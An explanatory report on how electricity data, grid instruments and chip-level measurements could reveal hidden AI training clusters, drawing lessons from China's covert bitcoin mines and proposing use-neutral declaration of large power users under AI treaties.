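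Training also has longer interruptions. Clusters regularly save their progress, and during these checkpoints power drops steeply and shoots back up tens of seconds later, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). Hardware failures stop the whole job until the operator restarts it from the last checkpoint. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

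Uptime Institute says that inference requests arrive and finish at different times, so inference doesn't create similar patterns. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements showing that training leaves about 3% of its maximum power unused at its peaks and inference about 21%. Power use for inference should rise and fall over a day with the number of people using the model, but the curve would be flatter if the company had customers on several continents or filled the quiet hours with other work.

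A bitcoin mine's hourly power use may identify it if the mine switches off when power is expensive. Suppose its machines use 20 joules per trillion guesses, so that making a quadrillion guesses a second takes 20 kW, or 480 kWh a day. If that earns $40 a day, the owner loses money whenever power costs more than about $83 per MWh. AI computing earns far more from the same power, so it normally keeps running. Denton's new power agreement reflected this difference. An hourly meter could therefore help show that a mine has been converted to AI, as long as the old mine reacted to prices and prices after the conversion were sometimes high enough that it would have switched off.

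### What different instruments would record

Suppose a 400 MW training cluster runs at full power for 80% of each second and at 40% power (160 MW) for the rest. Its average is:

0.8 × 400 MW + 0.2 × 160 MW = 352 MW

Each 15-minute interval contains 900 of these cycles. A billing meter would record 88 MWh in every interval and show a flat 352 MW, even though the load swung by 240 MW every second. A 30-second checkpoint at 160 MW would lower one reading to about 346 MW, which would be easy to overlook. A ten-minute restart at 160 MW would lower it to 224 MW. That dip would be easy to see, but it would be little evidence of AI because many faults and repairs also cause dips.

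The 240 MW swing is at the high end. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses published measurements to model training, and in its model power typically falls by about 30% between bursts of computing. In the same 400 MW cluster, power would then swing by 120 MW around an average of 376 MW, though the billing meter would still show a flat line.

Utilities have faster instruments too:

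| Instrument | Typical speed | What it would show for the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | One average every 15 minutes | A flat 352 MW |
| Control-room readings | One every 2 to 10 seconds | Scattered values between 160 and 400 MW |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30 or 60 values a second | The whole cycle |
| Fault recorder | Thousands of samples a second, usually for a few seconds | The cycle and the harmonics |

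The billing meter is where the utility's equipment meets the customer's. The other instruments are usually in substations, many of which have no phasor unit or fault recorder. Slow readings can also be misleading. An instrument that took exactly one reading a second would measure the example cluster at the same point in every cycle and show a constant load of either 400 or 160 MW.

Utilities have a reason to install faster recording equipment because large loads can threaten the grid's reliability. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, reports that rapid changes at one large facility can affect the grid as much as the loss of a large power plant. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) reports that large loads have already caused oscillations, which can develop within seconds. NERC's May alert therefore asked transmission companies for both continuous recording at computing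 sites and higher-resolution recording that starts when something goes wrong. The continuous recording, though lower in resolution, would be more useful for finding AI because a training run could go on for months without triggering a fault recorder.

NERC lets the sampling rate and storage time vary by facility, but refers companies to its existing standards. One of them, PRC-002, requires continuous recorders to store at least 30 values a second and keep the data available for 10 days. That is 2,880 five-minute recordings, plenty for an inspector already watching the site. An investigator who became suspicious a month later might find only the billing data, which utilities tend to keep for years.

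Access to the recordings is also limited. The alert lists grid planners, reliability coordinators, NERC and its regional bodies as recipients, and the data is meant for explaining disturbances. NERC protects confidential information and gives federal regulators an anonymized report on companies' responses. An AI inspector would need a new legal right to see the recordings, and an outside researcher has almost no chance of getting them.

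A site's response to a grid fault can also help identify it. Vercellino and colleagues describe a 2024 fault on a high-voltage line in Virginia that caused about 1,500 MW of data center load to disconnect from the grid within 82 seconds. Bitcoin mines also disconnect during disturbances, so this behavior is better evidence that a site isn't a smelter than that it runs AI.

### Finding a training run in a whole site's power

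*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* adapts a technique that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch drifts. Applied to a five-minute power recording, it works like this:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. In each piece, measure how strongly the power varies at each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the typical strength in that range.
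3. Find the path through the pieces that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around much.
4. Report training if the path's score is above a threshold that only 1% of recordings without a large training run would exceed.

The score in the third step is:

score = (total log strength along the path − total size of the jumps) / number of pieces

The path has to be able to bend because the frequency of a real training run drifts. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested network link slows the whole cluster. In the simulations, a simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency found 98% of runs when there was no drift, but only 23% when the frequency drifted by 0.4 cycles a second. The path method found all the runs with that much drift, and 96% of runs with far more.

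The detection method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second lowered it just as much, however many readings the meter took. A phasor measurement unit would be fast enough, but billing meters and most control-room readings would not.

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording, a site doing only inference would set off about three false alarms a day, because each day has 288 recordings. Combining the evidence from a whole day lowers the rate to roughly one false alarm per thousand site-days. An operator could sometimes hide training from this method, but that would generally require extra computing.

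The simulations also compare training with inference, not with smelters or arc furnaces, and their inference model is less well supported than their training model. Some inference, such as large offline batches, is periodic too, as are some of the chips' power controls. The method finds a regular rhythm in power use, so other evidence is needed to show that training causes it.

Its frequency range, which covers cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, may also be too narrow. Uptime Institute describes large changes in power every few seconds, and Choukse and colleagues say the drops can be tens of seconds apart, depending on the size of the job, so the largest training runs could fall outside the range. An observer can extend the range to slower cycles by using longer pieces, but would then have to rule out more of the ordinary equipment that switches on and off every minute or so.

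The method should easily tell training from a potline, because nothing in a potline pulses once a second. An arc furnace's power draw varies over the same range of frequencies as training, but irregularly. Both are predictions, because nobody has yet tried the method on recordings from real sites.

### Measuring the chips directly

Researchers have identified AI training from the power use of a single chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy when tested on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power when the chip updated the model, a step that inference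 doesn't include.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power and temperature, to detect AI training. The data covered 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as something else, as well as 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to AI. The classifier was about 98% accurate and needs no extra sensor. But the readings come from the operator's own software, so the operator could falsify them.

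*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a different approach, which doesn't require examples of forbidden work. The inspector first records a chip doing what its owner has declared, then later looks for anything that differs from that recording. On one H200, this caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method depends on the first recording being honest and complete. It would also need work before use on a large site, since 100,000 chips with the same false-alarm rate would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

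These methods can check a data center that its owner has already declared, but they can't find an unknown one, because the inspector must be next to the chips or at least trust the data that comes from them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes power meters inside data centers as one of six possible layers of checks, but says that inspectors would still need suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better ways to predict how much power a given job should use.

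Even a trusted meter can't measure computing very precisely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes from tests on Nvidia A100s that power readings alone give only a loose bound on how much work the chips did.

### Power smoothing

Data centers have good reasons to flatten their load even if they aren't hiding anything. Utilities may limit how fast a customer's demand can change, and a steadier load puts less strain on the data center's equipment.

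The chips can do some of the smoothing themselves. Nvidia lets operators of its GB200 systems limit how quickly power rises and set a minimum power draw for the chips while idle. Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of the chips' rated power and found that it increased energy use by 10.5%.

The result is similar for the example cluster if the minimum applies to its whole load. The cluster would alternate between 400 and 360 MW and average 392 MW, 11% more than before. The swing would shrink from 240 MW to 40 MW. A fast recorder could still measure a swing of that size, but the swing would be harder to separate from other changes on a busy site.

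Software can do something similar by giving idle chips unimportant work. Microsoft's version slowed training by less than 5%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software the company could install on its existing machines. Oracle says the smoothing built into some newer Nvidia racks lasts only one or two years, depending on use, while Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with a chip's typical five years.

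Batteries have the greatest effect. A battery that charges while the chips wait and discharges while they compute could flatten the load at the grid connection almost perfectly, without using power for pointless work. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining batteries in the server racks with smoothing on the chips.

An inspector with access to the site could put a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, since it has to charge and discharge in step with the training. If the battery is inside the rack, the meter has to go there too. A utility that sees only the grid connection can't do this. As clusters grow, utilities will have more reason to insist on smoothing, so the signal that is easiest to find today may fade at the largest sites.

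### Is a flat 10 MW load evidence of AI?

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that power records can identify AI. A utility can see a steady 10 MW load, but many other customers have one. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. Chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals can have similar loads. So can smelters and bitcoin mines, some of which draw up to 500 MW.

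This argument is sound for ordinary meter data. It is weaker if the utility has fast recordings, or if the investigator knows what used to be at the site, as they would at an old smelter. How much that knowledge helps depends on the kind of conversion.

When a closed smelter's load climbs from almost nothing to 400 MW, the utility will notice, but the billing data might not show whether the owner has installed computers or restarted the potline. Like a data center's load, a restarted potline's load rises over months, because workers bring the cells back in groups, and then levels off. Harmonics would probably distinguish the two, and a regular swing every second or so would point to training. Koopmanschap and Barten are right that the meter alone doesn't identify AI, but the utility would hardly need the meter for that here, because in practice it would ask the owner.

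**Load replacement.** How clearly a meter shows the change depends on the old plant. At a steel mill, the furnace's hourly rise and fall would disappear, and even a 15-minute meter would show that the site had stopped making steel in batches. At a smelter, only the dip during the switch would show. The change is hardest to detect at a bitcoin mine, where one flat load replaces another and the dip may be small. If the mine never adjusted its load to power prices, an ordinary meter might show nothing. A fast recorder could still reveal training, but it might miss a conversion to inference. NERC's alert offers another way to find out, because it lists a switch from mining to AI training as a change that should prompt a new review.

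**Shared supply.** A utility can see a 10 MW load that has its own meter. Inside a 400 MW smelter, the same load is 2.5% of the total, not much more than the 7 MW that a single malfunctioning cell can add. Koopmanschap and Barten are therefore too optimistic about what the utility can see of small clusters at large plants.

Fast recordings would help most at a smelter. If the 40 MW of computers in the earlier shared-supply example were training a model, and their load swung by the same proportion as the 400 MW cluster's, the site's load would move by 24 MW every second, or about 6% of the total, while the smelter's own load stayed almost steady. At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner in September 2025, the same proportional swing in the 22.5 MW of AI capacity beside 245 MW of mining could have moved the site's load by about 5%. An arc furnace's own swings could be several times larger than the cluster's,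 so an observer would need either a long recording to find a regular rhythm among them or a separate meter on the computer building.

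## What happened to China's bitcoin-mining power after the 2021 ban?

Nearly half of the power may have gone back to bitcoin mining within months. China's mines drew about 5,000 MW before the government banned them in mid-2021, and by January 2022 covert mines were drawing perhaps 2,100 to 2,500 MW. The rest is harder to trace because reports on the crackdown covered the miners and their machines, not the grid connections they left behind. The search for covert mines is better documented. The owners of these mines were trying to keep their computers secret, unlike the owners of the American conversions.

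### How much power the mines used

Estimates of China's bitcoin mining usually start from hashrate, the number of guesses per second that mining machines make at bitcoin's puzzle. Most miners join a pool, which combines their machines and shares out the coins, and the pool's operator can see roughly where members connect from. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, obtained location data from four pools. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that China's share of the world's hashrate had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before the national ban.

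Cambridge also estimates the power of the whole bitcoin network. In mid-2019 it estimated current power use at 7.5 GW and annual consumption at 53 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million MWh), an average of 6 GW, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *The Cost of Sound Money*. For 2021, Cambridge first estimated 104 TWh (11.9 GW) and later cut this to 89 TWh (10.2 GW), according to Blockworks. The cut was part of a wider revision that Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, attributed to evidence that Cambridge's index had sometimes been too high.

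Multiplying the network's power by China's share gives a rough load:

- September 2019: 75.5% of 6 to 7.5 GW = about 4,500 to 5,700 MW
- April 2021: 46% of 10.2 to 11.9 GW = about 4,700 to 5,500 MW

China's share of the network's computing power fell by more than a third, but its electrical load barely changed because the network was growing. This calculation assumes that Chinese machines were as efficient as everyone else's and that April 2021 was a typical month of that year. It also relies on data from four pools with only about 37% of the network's computing power. Three of those pools were Chinese, so the sample may overstate China's share.

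Even so, 5,000 MW is more than 12 smelters of 400 MW each would use. But it was only about 0.5% of China's electricity use in 2021, so national statistics are unlikely to show where it went.

Most of the mines were in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan, where energy was cheap and plentiful, according to Dialogue Earth. Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia relied mainly on coal, while Sichuan and Yunnan relied mainly on hydropower. Many miners moved their machines with the seasons. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. If the total stayed near 5,000 MW, Sichuan's load rose by about 2,300 MW and Xinjiang's fell by about as much. Many grid connections therefore sat idle for part of every year.

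Some mines in Yunnan avoided the state grid's fees by buying electricity directly from power plants. A grid company has no meter at a mine with a private line to a dam. Fortune (2021) reported that the province wanted to force these mines onto the grid, where officials could cut them off later.

### Where the power went

Inner Mongolia acted first, announcing in March 2021 that it would close its cryptocurrency mines by the end of April, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021). Qinghai, Yunnan and Sichuan followed in June. Many miners shipped their machines abroad. American hashrate rose from 26 exahashes (quintillion guesses) per second in June 2021 to 71 in January 2022, so the ban probably helped to fill American mines of the kind that developers are now converting to AI.

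After miners shipped their machines abroad, what happened to the electricity they had been using probably varied by region. Inner Mongolia wanted to use less electricity. It had missed its 2019 energy-saving target, and an analyst at the think tank Agora Energiewende told Sixth Tone that the region hadn't changed how it supplied power, so it could meet its emission targets only by cutting demand. A coal plant that loses a customer can burn less coal, which would leave no spare electricity for a data center.

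Nationally, the government also wanted to redirect power to other industries. An article on the Chinese news site 环球网 presented the ban as a way to send electricity to the real economy and prevent shortages from causing job losses. A coal shortage caused power cuts across much of China that autumn, so other users would have readily taken the electricity the mines stopped using.

Hydropower is different because a river keeps flowing even when no one needs the electricity. In September 2021, a notice from the national planning commission and ten other authorities barred power plants, especially small hydropower plants, from supplying mines through the grid or over private lines, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). In the rainy season, dams in the southwest can produce more electricity than their customers need. Some plants that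 lost a mine probably let the water run past their turbines, especially if they lacked a good grid connection.

### Did any of it go to AI?

In February 2022 China launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan to build data centers in regions with plentiful energy and use them to serve the crowded east. Two of its eight national hubs overlap with former bitcoin-mining regions, one in Inner Mongolia and one shared by Sichuan and Chongqing. Xinjiang and Yunnan, which were also mining regions, have no hub.

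The overlap isn't evidence that AI took over the mines' power. Inner Mongolia is more than twice the size of France, so a new data center there could be hundreds of miles from the nearest old mine. To document reuse, someone would have to show that a particular substation or power contract served a mine first and AI computers later, as public records show for Denton and Helios in Texas.

In August 2020, Inner Mongolia canceled cheap power for 21 of its 30 mines and urged mines to leave or "transform to state-supported cloud computing firms", according to Forkast's *China’s bitcoin miners flee Inner Mongolia ahead of crypto mining ban*. The article doesn't name a mine that became a cloud computing firm, but this is weak evidence that none did, because it dates from 2021, before AI companies were rushing to find sites with power.

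The old mines would also have been less useful for AI than a big American one. An early Cambridge map put Inner Mongolia's share of the world's hashrate at 8.07%, according to Asia Times. At 2019 power levels, this is about 480 to 610 MW. Spread over 30 mines, that averages 16 to 20 MW each, well below the 67 MW of grid power needed for the 90-day H100 training run in the earlier example. Sichuan's mines had more power in total, but much of it was cheap only in the rainy season, and owners of expensive AI chips want to run them all year.

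Some computing capacity may even have moved the other way, from data centers to mining. A Reuters report republished by GulfBase (2025) quoted a source at a mining-machine maker who said that local governments had overinvested in data centers, and that the resulting glut of electricity and computing power had helped mining recover. This is one anonymous account, but it is consistent with the frequent use of "data center" in China as a euphemism for a mine.

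### How officials looked for the mines

Before Inner Mongolia's 2020 decision, inspectors visited more than 30 companies that described themselves as big-data or cloud businesses and found that 21 were running bitcoin mines, according to CoinDesk. The Block's *Bitcoin mining farms in China's Inner Mongolia region are set to face* (2020) reported that the owners included the mining-machine makers Bitmain and Ebang and the state-owned China Telecom. The companies had been claiming an electricity discount of 0.1 yuan (about 1.4 US cents) per kilowatt-hour.

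The power company was already billing these sites, so it knew where they were and how much electricity they used. But it had them in the wrong customer category, and officials had to go inside to correct it. The same could happen with AI, since the contract for a cluster that breaks an agreement might well describe it accurately as a data center.

The search for mines widened after the ban. Inner Mongolia's list of places to check included industrial parks, private power plants and internet cafes, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021). The region also set up a hotline for tips about mines, including those disguised as cloud data centers, Forkast reported. Later in 2021, after officials had inspected dozens of sites in person, it hired a contractor for $46,000 to help find hidden mines. The tender's requirements included techniques for distinguishing mines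 from other big-data and cloud projects, according to The Block's *China's Inner Mongolia hires contractor to search for illegal crypto mining*.

Other provinces acted against mining through the power supply. Yunnan's energy regulator ordered inspections of the electricity used for mining, according to Forkast's *Chinese province of Yunnan puts crypto mining under the microscope*. Sichuan identified 26 suspected projects and told power companies to stop supplying them. The national planning commission asked local officials to investigate abnormal power use.

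The coastal province of Jiangsu started with internet traffic instead. Mining machines must stay connected to their mining pool, and investigators can trace those connections to a physical location and then to an electricity account. The province found about 4,500 internet addresses linked to mining that used 260,000 kWh a day, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021). About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions. Neighboring Zhejiang found 184 suspicious addresses in a similar search.

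Jiangsu's total is an average load of only 10.8 MW (260,000 kWh / 24 hours), or 2.4 kW per address. One or two mining machines draw about that much, which would be barely noticeable in the metered electricity use of a university or a state company. The search shows that a government can find extremely small mines if it has a good first lead. It is poor evidence that electricity records can reveal mines on their own, because this method uses them only after internet traffic has pointed to a location.

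Some cities asked data centers to report on themselves. In 2022, Shanghai's economic and planning commissions told operators in a notice to check their own sites and customers for mining and to sign a pledge not to take part. Companies that broke the pledge faced higher power prices and a mark on their public credit record.

### The mine that used a tenth of a city's power

One case that casts doubt on utility data comes from Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province (not the larger Fuzhou on the coast). A company there ran about 160,000 mining machines and used around 10% of the city's electricity from 2017 to 2020, according to *Official confesses to 'blindly promote virtual currency mining' in anti-graft documentary* (Yang, 2023). At 1.4 kW each, which was typical at the time, the machines would have drawn about 220 MW with all of them running.

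The city's Communist Party chief, Xiao Yi, promoted the company as a "big data" and "cloud computing" success. The central government told local authorities in 2018 to help mining companies leave the business and banned new projects under any label. Xiao had city departments invent statistics and reclassify the company's electricity use. He also pushed government agencies to provide more than 2.4 billion yuan in loans, guarantees and other support, partly for a new data center.

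Anti-corruption authorities placed Xiao under investigation in May 2021, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison, according to ForkLog's *Former Jiangxi official Yi Xiao sentenced to life in prison for corruption*. The charges also involved bribes worth more than 125 million yuan, so the bribes, rather than the power data, may have led investigators to Fuzhou.

A load that size would have shown up on any meter, but the deception worked because the person with the most authority over the city's records wanted the mine to stay. Beijing has since tried to change that incentive by counting a ban on new mines when it assesses how well local governments save energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Ouyang's *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (2021) reports that in November 2021 the national planning commission said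 it would focus on industrial-scale mining and on state-owned organizations that mine, so officials evidently thought state bodies were part of the problem.

### What outsiders could see

The main evidence available outside China was Cambridge's map, which wrongly showed no mining in China in July and August 2021. For September, it showed a Chinese hashrate of 30.47 EH/s, or 22.29% of the world total, and in January 2022 the share was still 21.11%.

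The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) acknowledged that miners could hardly have built that much hidden capacity in a month. More likely, many never stopped mining, but routed their connections through foreign servers during the worst of the crackdown and switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident. The map also showed Germany and Ireland with a combined 5% of the world's mining, although Cambridge knew of no significant mines in either country.

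Cambridge published the August 2021 figure that October, but it didn't publish the September figure, which showed the hidden mining, until May 2022. For those seven months, anyone relying on the map would have thought the ban had worked completely. Outsiders therefore detected the mining about eight months after September 2021, and even then they had only a national total, with no list of sites. Cambridge thought the covert miners were mostly using off-grid electricity and small, scattered locations.

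Later estimates and sales of mining machines suggest that mining in China never stopped. In late 2025, the mining company Luxor put China's share of the global hash rate at 14.05%, or about 145 EH/s, behind only the United States and Russia, according to TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025). The data company CryptoQuant estimated 15% to 20%. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, and a source told Reuters that the share passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025.

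*China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) equates 100 EH/s with about 1,300 MW, a ratio that can be used to convert Luxor's estimate into megawatts. Only very efficient machines achieve 13 MW per EH/s, and older ones might need 20 MW.

| Date | China's share of hashrate | Estimated load |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4,500–5,700 MW |
| April 2021 | 46% | 4,700–5,500 MW |
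| January 2022 | 21.11% | 2,100–2,500 MW |
| Late 2025 | 14.05% | 1,900–2,900 MW |

The January 2022 row uses the network's average power for 2021. If these figures are roughly right, China's covert mines drew about as much power in 2025 as they did a few months after the ban, although China's share of the world's mining had fallen by a third.

Estimates of how much bitcoin mining has shut down in China are uncertain. In December 2025, officials inspected mines in Xinjiang, and Jack Kong, who runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, said that about 100 EH/s had disappeared from the network and at least 400,000 machines had shut down. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) compared figures from individual pools and found that the steepest falls were in pools serving North America, where a cold snap had led miners to cut their power use. Most of the lost hashrate soon came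 back, and only about 20 EH/s that stayed offline appeared to be from Xinjiang.

At Harper's ratio, the two accounts differ by about 1,040 MW, more than two large smelters use. Both could be partly right if some miners switched off for a few days while inspectors were nearby.

Chinese officials may have tolerated 2,000 MW of mining rather than failed to find it. TheEnergyMag reports that they allowed mines in remote parts of Xinjiang as long as the miners kept quiet, and that miners who boasted on social media may have provoked the inspections. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that the region has a lot of energy it can't send elsewhere. Local officials with surplus power have little reason to look hard for the miners buying it.

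### How much of this applies to AI

China's hidden mines show that a country can contain gigawatts of unauthorized computing for years. In late 2025, mining in China drew roughly 28 to 43 times the 67 MW needed for the H100 training run. But an AI developer couldn't spread a training run across as many sites as miners did. At Jiangsu's average of 2.4 kW per address, 67 MW would need about 28,000 addresses, and the chips at all of them would have to exchange results every second or so over ordinary internet connections. Distance between machines hardly matters for mining, but a training cluster needs most of its chips in one place or a few. Its heavier cooling also makes it much easier to spot by satellite.

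Bitcoin mines are also easier to stop and move than AI data centers. Jiang Zhuoer, who runs the mining pool BTC.TOP, told Forkast that Inner Mongolia shut its bitcoin mines down every winter when power was short. An AI developer can pause a training run too, but every idle day wastes far more money, and inspectors could still find the cooling equipment.

Covert AI data centers also differ from covert mines in how they get their chips. China bans mining but lets companies make and sell mining machines, so a covert miner can buy them domestically. Advanced AI chips come from fewer suppliers, and foreign governments already track their sales closely. The revival of Chinese mining was visible in the revenue of Canaan, which makes mining machines, without anyone locating a mine. Records of AI chip sales could similarly be used to detect signs of covert AI data centers.

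In other ways, AI would be harder to find. Anyone can estimate the bitcoin network's total hashrate from public data, so outsiders knew roughly how much mining there was and only had to locate it. AI has no comparable public total. The internet search in Jiangsu worked because a mine has to connect to a pool, whereas a training cluster can run for months without an outside connection. A company answering users' questions does need a connection, but its traffic would look much like that of any other online service.

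The Chinese searches also relied on officials' powers to read electricity accounts, trace internet addresses, enter buildings and order power plants to cut off a customer, which a foreign inspector wouldn't have. If the Chinese government itself were hiding an AI cluster, the side hiding it would hold all of those powers, as happened on a small scale in Fuzhou. Foreign observers would be more like Luxor and Cambridge, which could estimate a national total but couldn't identify the sites it came from. A 67 MW cluster is a much larger target than most hidden mines, but even intelligence agencies would have to search for it without the meter readings.

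## Should every large electricity user have to declare itself, whatever it says the power is for?

Every large electricity user should probably have to declare itself if governments ever sign an agreement limiting AI. A list of every site that can draw more than about 10 MW would give inspectors a reason to visit a smelter that wouldn't appear on a list of data centers. It would do little about small clusters, and it would need rules for sites that generate their own power. Without an agreement, the case is much weaker, because a government can ask its utilities who uses the most electricity in the country.

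### What a list of data centers misses

Suppose a government has promised to declare its data centers, and AI chips are running inside one of its 400 MW aluminum smelters. The government leaves the site off its list because, officially, it makes aluminum. Inspectors visit the declared data centers, count the chips and find nothing wrong. They have no right to enter the smelter and no particular reason to ask. Satellite images show a large substation at the site, but an ordinary smelter would also have one.

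A use-neutral list would include sites based on how much electricity they can draw, regardless of what they use it for. Each entry would give the site's location, maximum demand, power sources and stated use. If the government left the smelter off the list, anyone with a satellite image of the substation could see that a large user was missing. If the government listed the site as a smelter, inspectors could check by going inside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that a data center is immediately recognizable from the inside.

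Inspectors could catch some false entries from paperwork alone. A smelter that makes 250,000 tonnes of aluminum a year takes in about 1,300 tonnes of alumina (its main raw material) and ships out nearly 700 tonnes of metal every day. The operator of a fake smelter would have to explain why these shipments had stopped. The check is much weaker when a smelter shares its power supply with computers, because a smelter that gives them a tenth of its power still makes about nine-tenths of its metal.

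### Do any published proposals include such a list?

None of the main proposals appears to require every large electricity user to declare itself. The closest is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would require governments to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Governments would have 120 days to report each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and serial numbers, and would update the register at least every 90 days. A smelter full of AI chips would have to be registered, but a government that wanted to hide the chips wouldn't register them, and heavy electricity use alone wouldn't require a site to be registered.

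An appendix to the draft comes closer, suggesting that inspectors might visit all aluminum smelters to check that none has secretly become a data center. By the tenth day of the agreement, investigators would be looking into every site with especially high or unusual power use, including desalination plants. This check would apply almost regardless of what a site says its power is for, but the investigators would have to work out for themselves which sites to visit.

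Other proposals recognize the problem but don't require every large electricity user to declare itself. Wasil and colleagues warn that a state could disguise a data center as another energy-hungry facility, but they describe inspecting only declared data centers. Scher and Thiergart consider a list of all data centers above about 5 MW and argue against relying on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes inspections for undeclared clusters, but only as a supplementary measure, after satellite images or public information have pointed to a suspicious site. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that states can learn about each other's computing and power investments in broad terms by observing from outside, without asking permission or requiring declarations.

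Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including all five of these, and sorted their methods of finding hidden computing into eight categories. Five of the eight proposals include monitoring power use, but none of the categories is a declaration by all large power users. The idea of listing these users whatever the power is for is therefore an inference from these proposals and from older treaties, and nobody seems to have worked out its details or tested it against critics.

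### The part of verification that fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks:

- **Preventing escape** means making sure that chips already under monitoring don't break the rules.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition** means making sure that newly made chips go to monitored sites.
- **Detecting hidden capacity** means finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

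As the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, monitoring known chips gets more expensive but still works, because inspectors watch each chip and can cut the power as a last resort. Tracking new chips also still works fairly well. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, so governments could halt production if tracking failed.

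Finding hidden chips is different because small sites look ordinary. At about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, a data center needs a big cooling plant. At 1 MW it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 kW it fits in a 12-meter shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to fail, somewhere below 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding the site. They think even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if somebody is hiding them.

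The eight proposals in the review pay less attention to finding hidden chips than to controlling known or new ones. By the review's count, they contain 15 kinds of measure for controlling known chips, 11 for new chips and eight for finding hidden ones.

A list of all large electricity users, whatever they use the power for, would help inspectors find chips hidden at those sites. Inspectors wouldn't have to identify AI from meter readings, and the many ordinary factories with similar loads would only add to the number of sites they have to visit.

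The list could also expose a cluster far below the threshold if it sits inside a large plant. A 5 MW cluster in a 400 MW smelter would be at a declared site, unlike the same cluster in an ordinary warehouse. Scher and colleagues' assessment in the draft treaty is similar for stand-alone sites. They rate power monitoring as very useful for checking other countries at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, and don't list it as useful at 1,000 or below.

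### Rules that already make ordinary businesses declare themselves

The best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Since 1997, it has required member states to declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of organic chemicals, even those not on its lists of dangerous substances. The limit drops to 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons. The rule covers these plants because of what they could make, since a pesticide factory, for example, may have equipment that could also produce chemical weapons. Similarly, a 400 MW grid connection could supply either a potline or a large AI cluster.

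Before the pandemic, the organization that enforces the convention carried out 241 industry inspections a year. About 170 of these were at ordinary plants. There were more than 4,000 such plants, so roughly 4% were inspected each year. Wasil and colleagues write that an industry inspection involves a tour, an agreed inspection plan, a physical check and a review of the plant's records.

Members can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site they suspect. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, presumably because it amounts to a public accusation. Random visits avoid this problem because a computer picks the site, so an inspector's arrival at a smelter doesn't imply suspicion.

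AI proposals borrow more often from nuclear inspection. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) one by one. Under the older rules, the agency mostly checked nuclear material that states had declared. The Additional Protocol, an optional agreement from 1997, requires states that join it to declare much more, including some factories that make nuclear equipment, and lets inspectors visit undeclared places.

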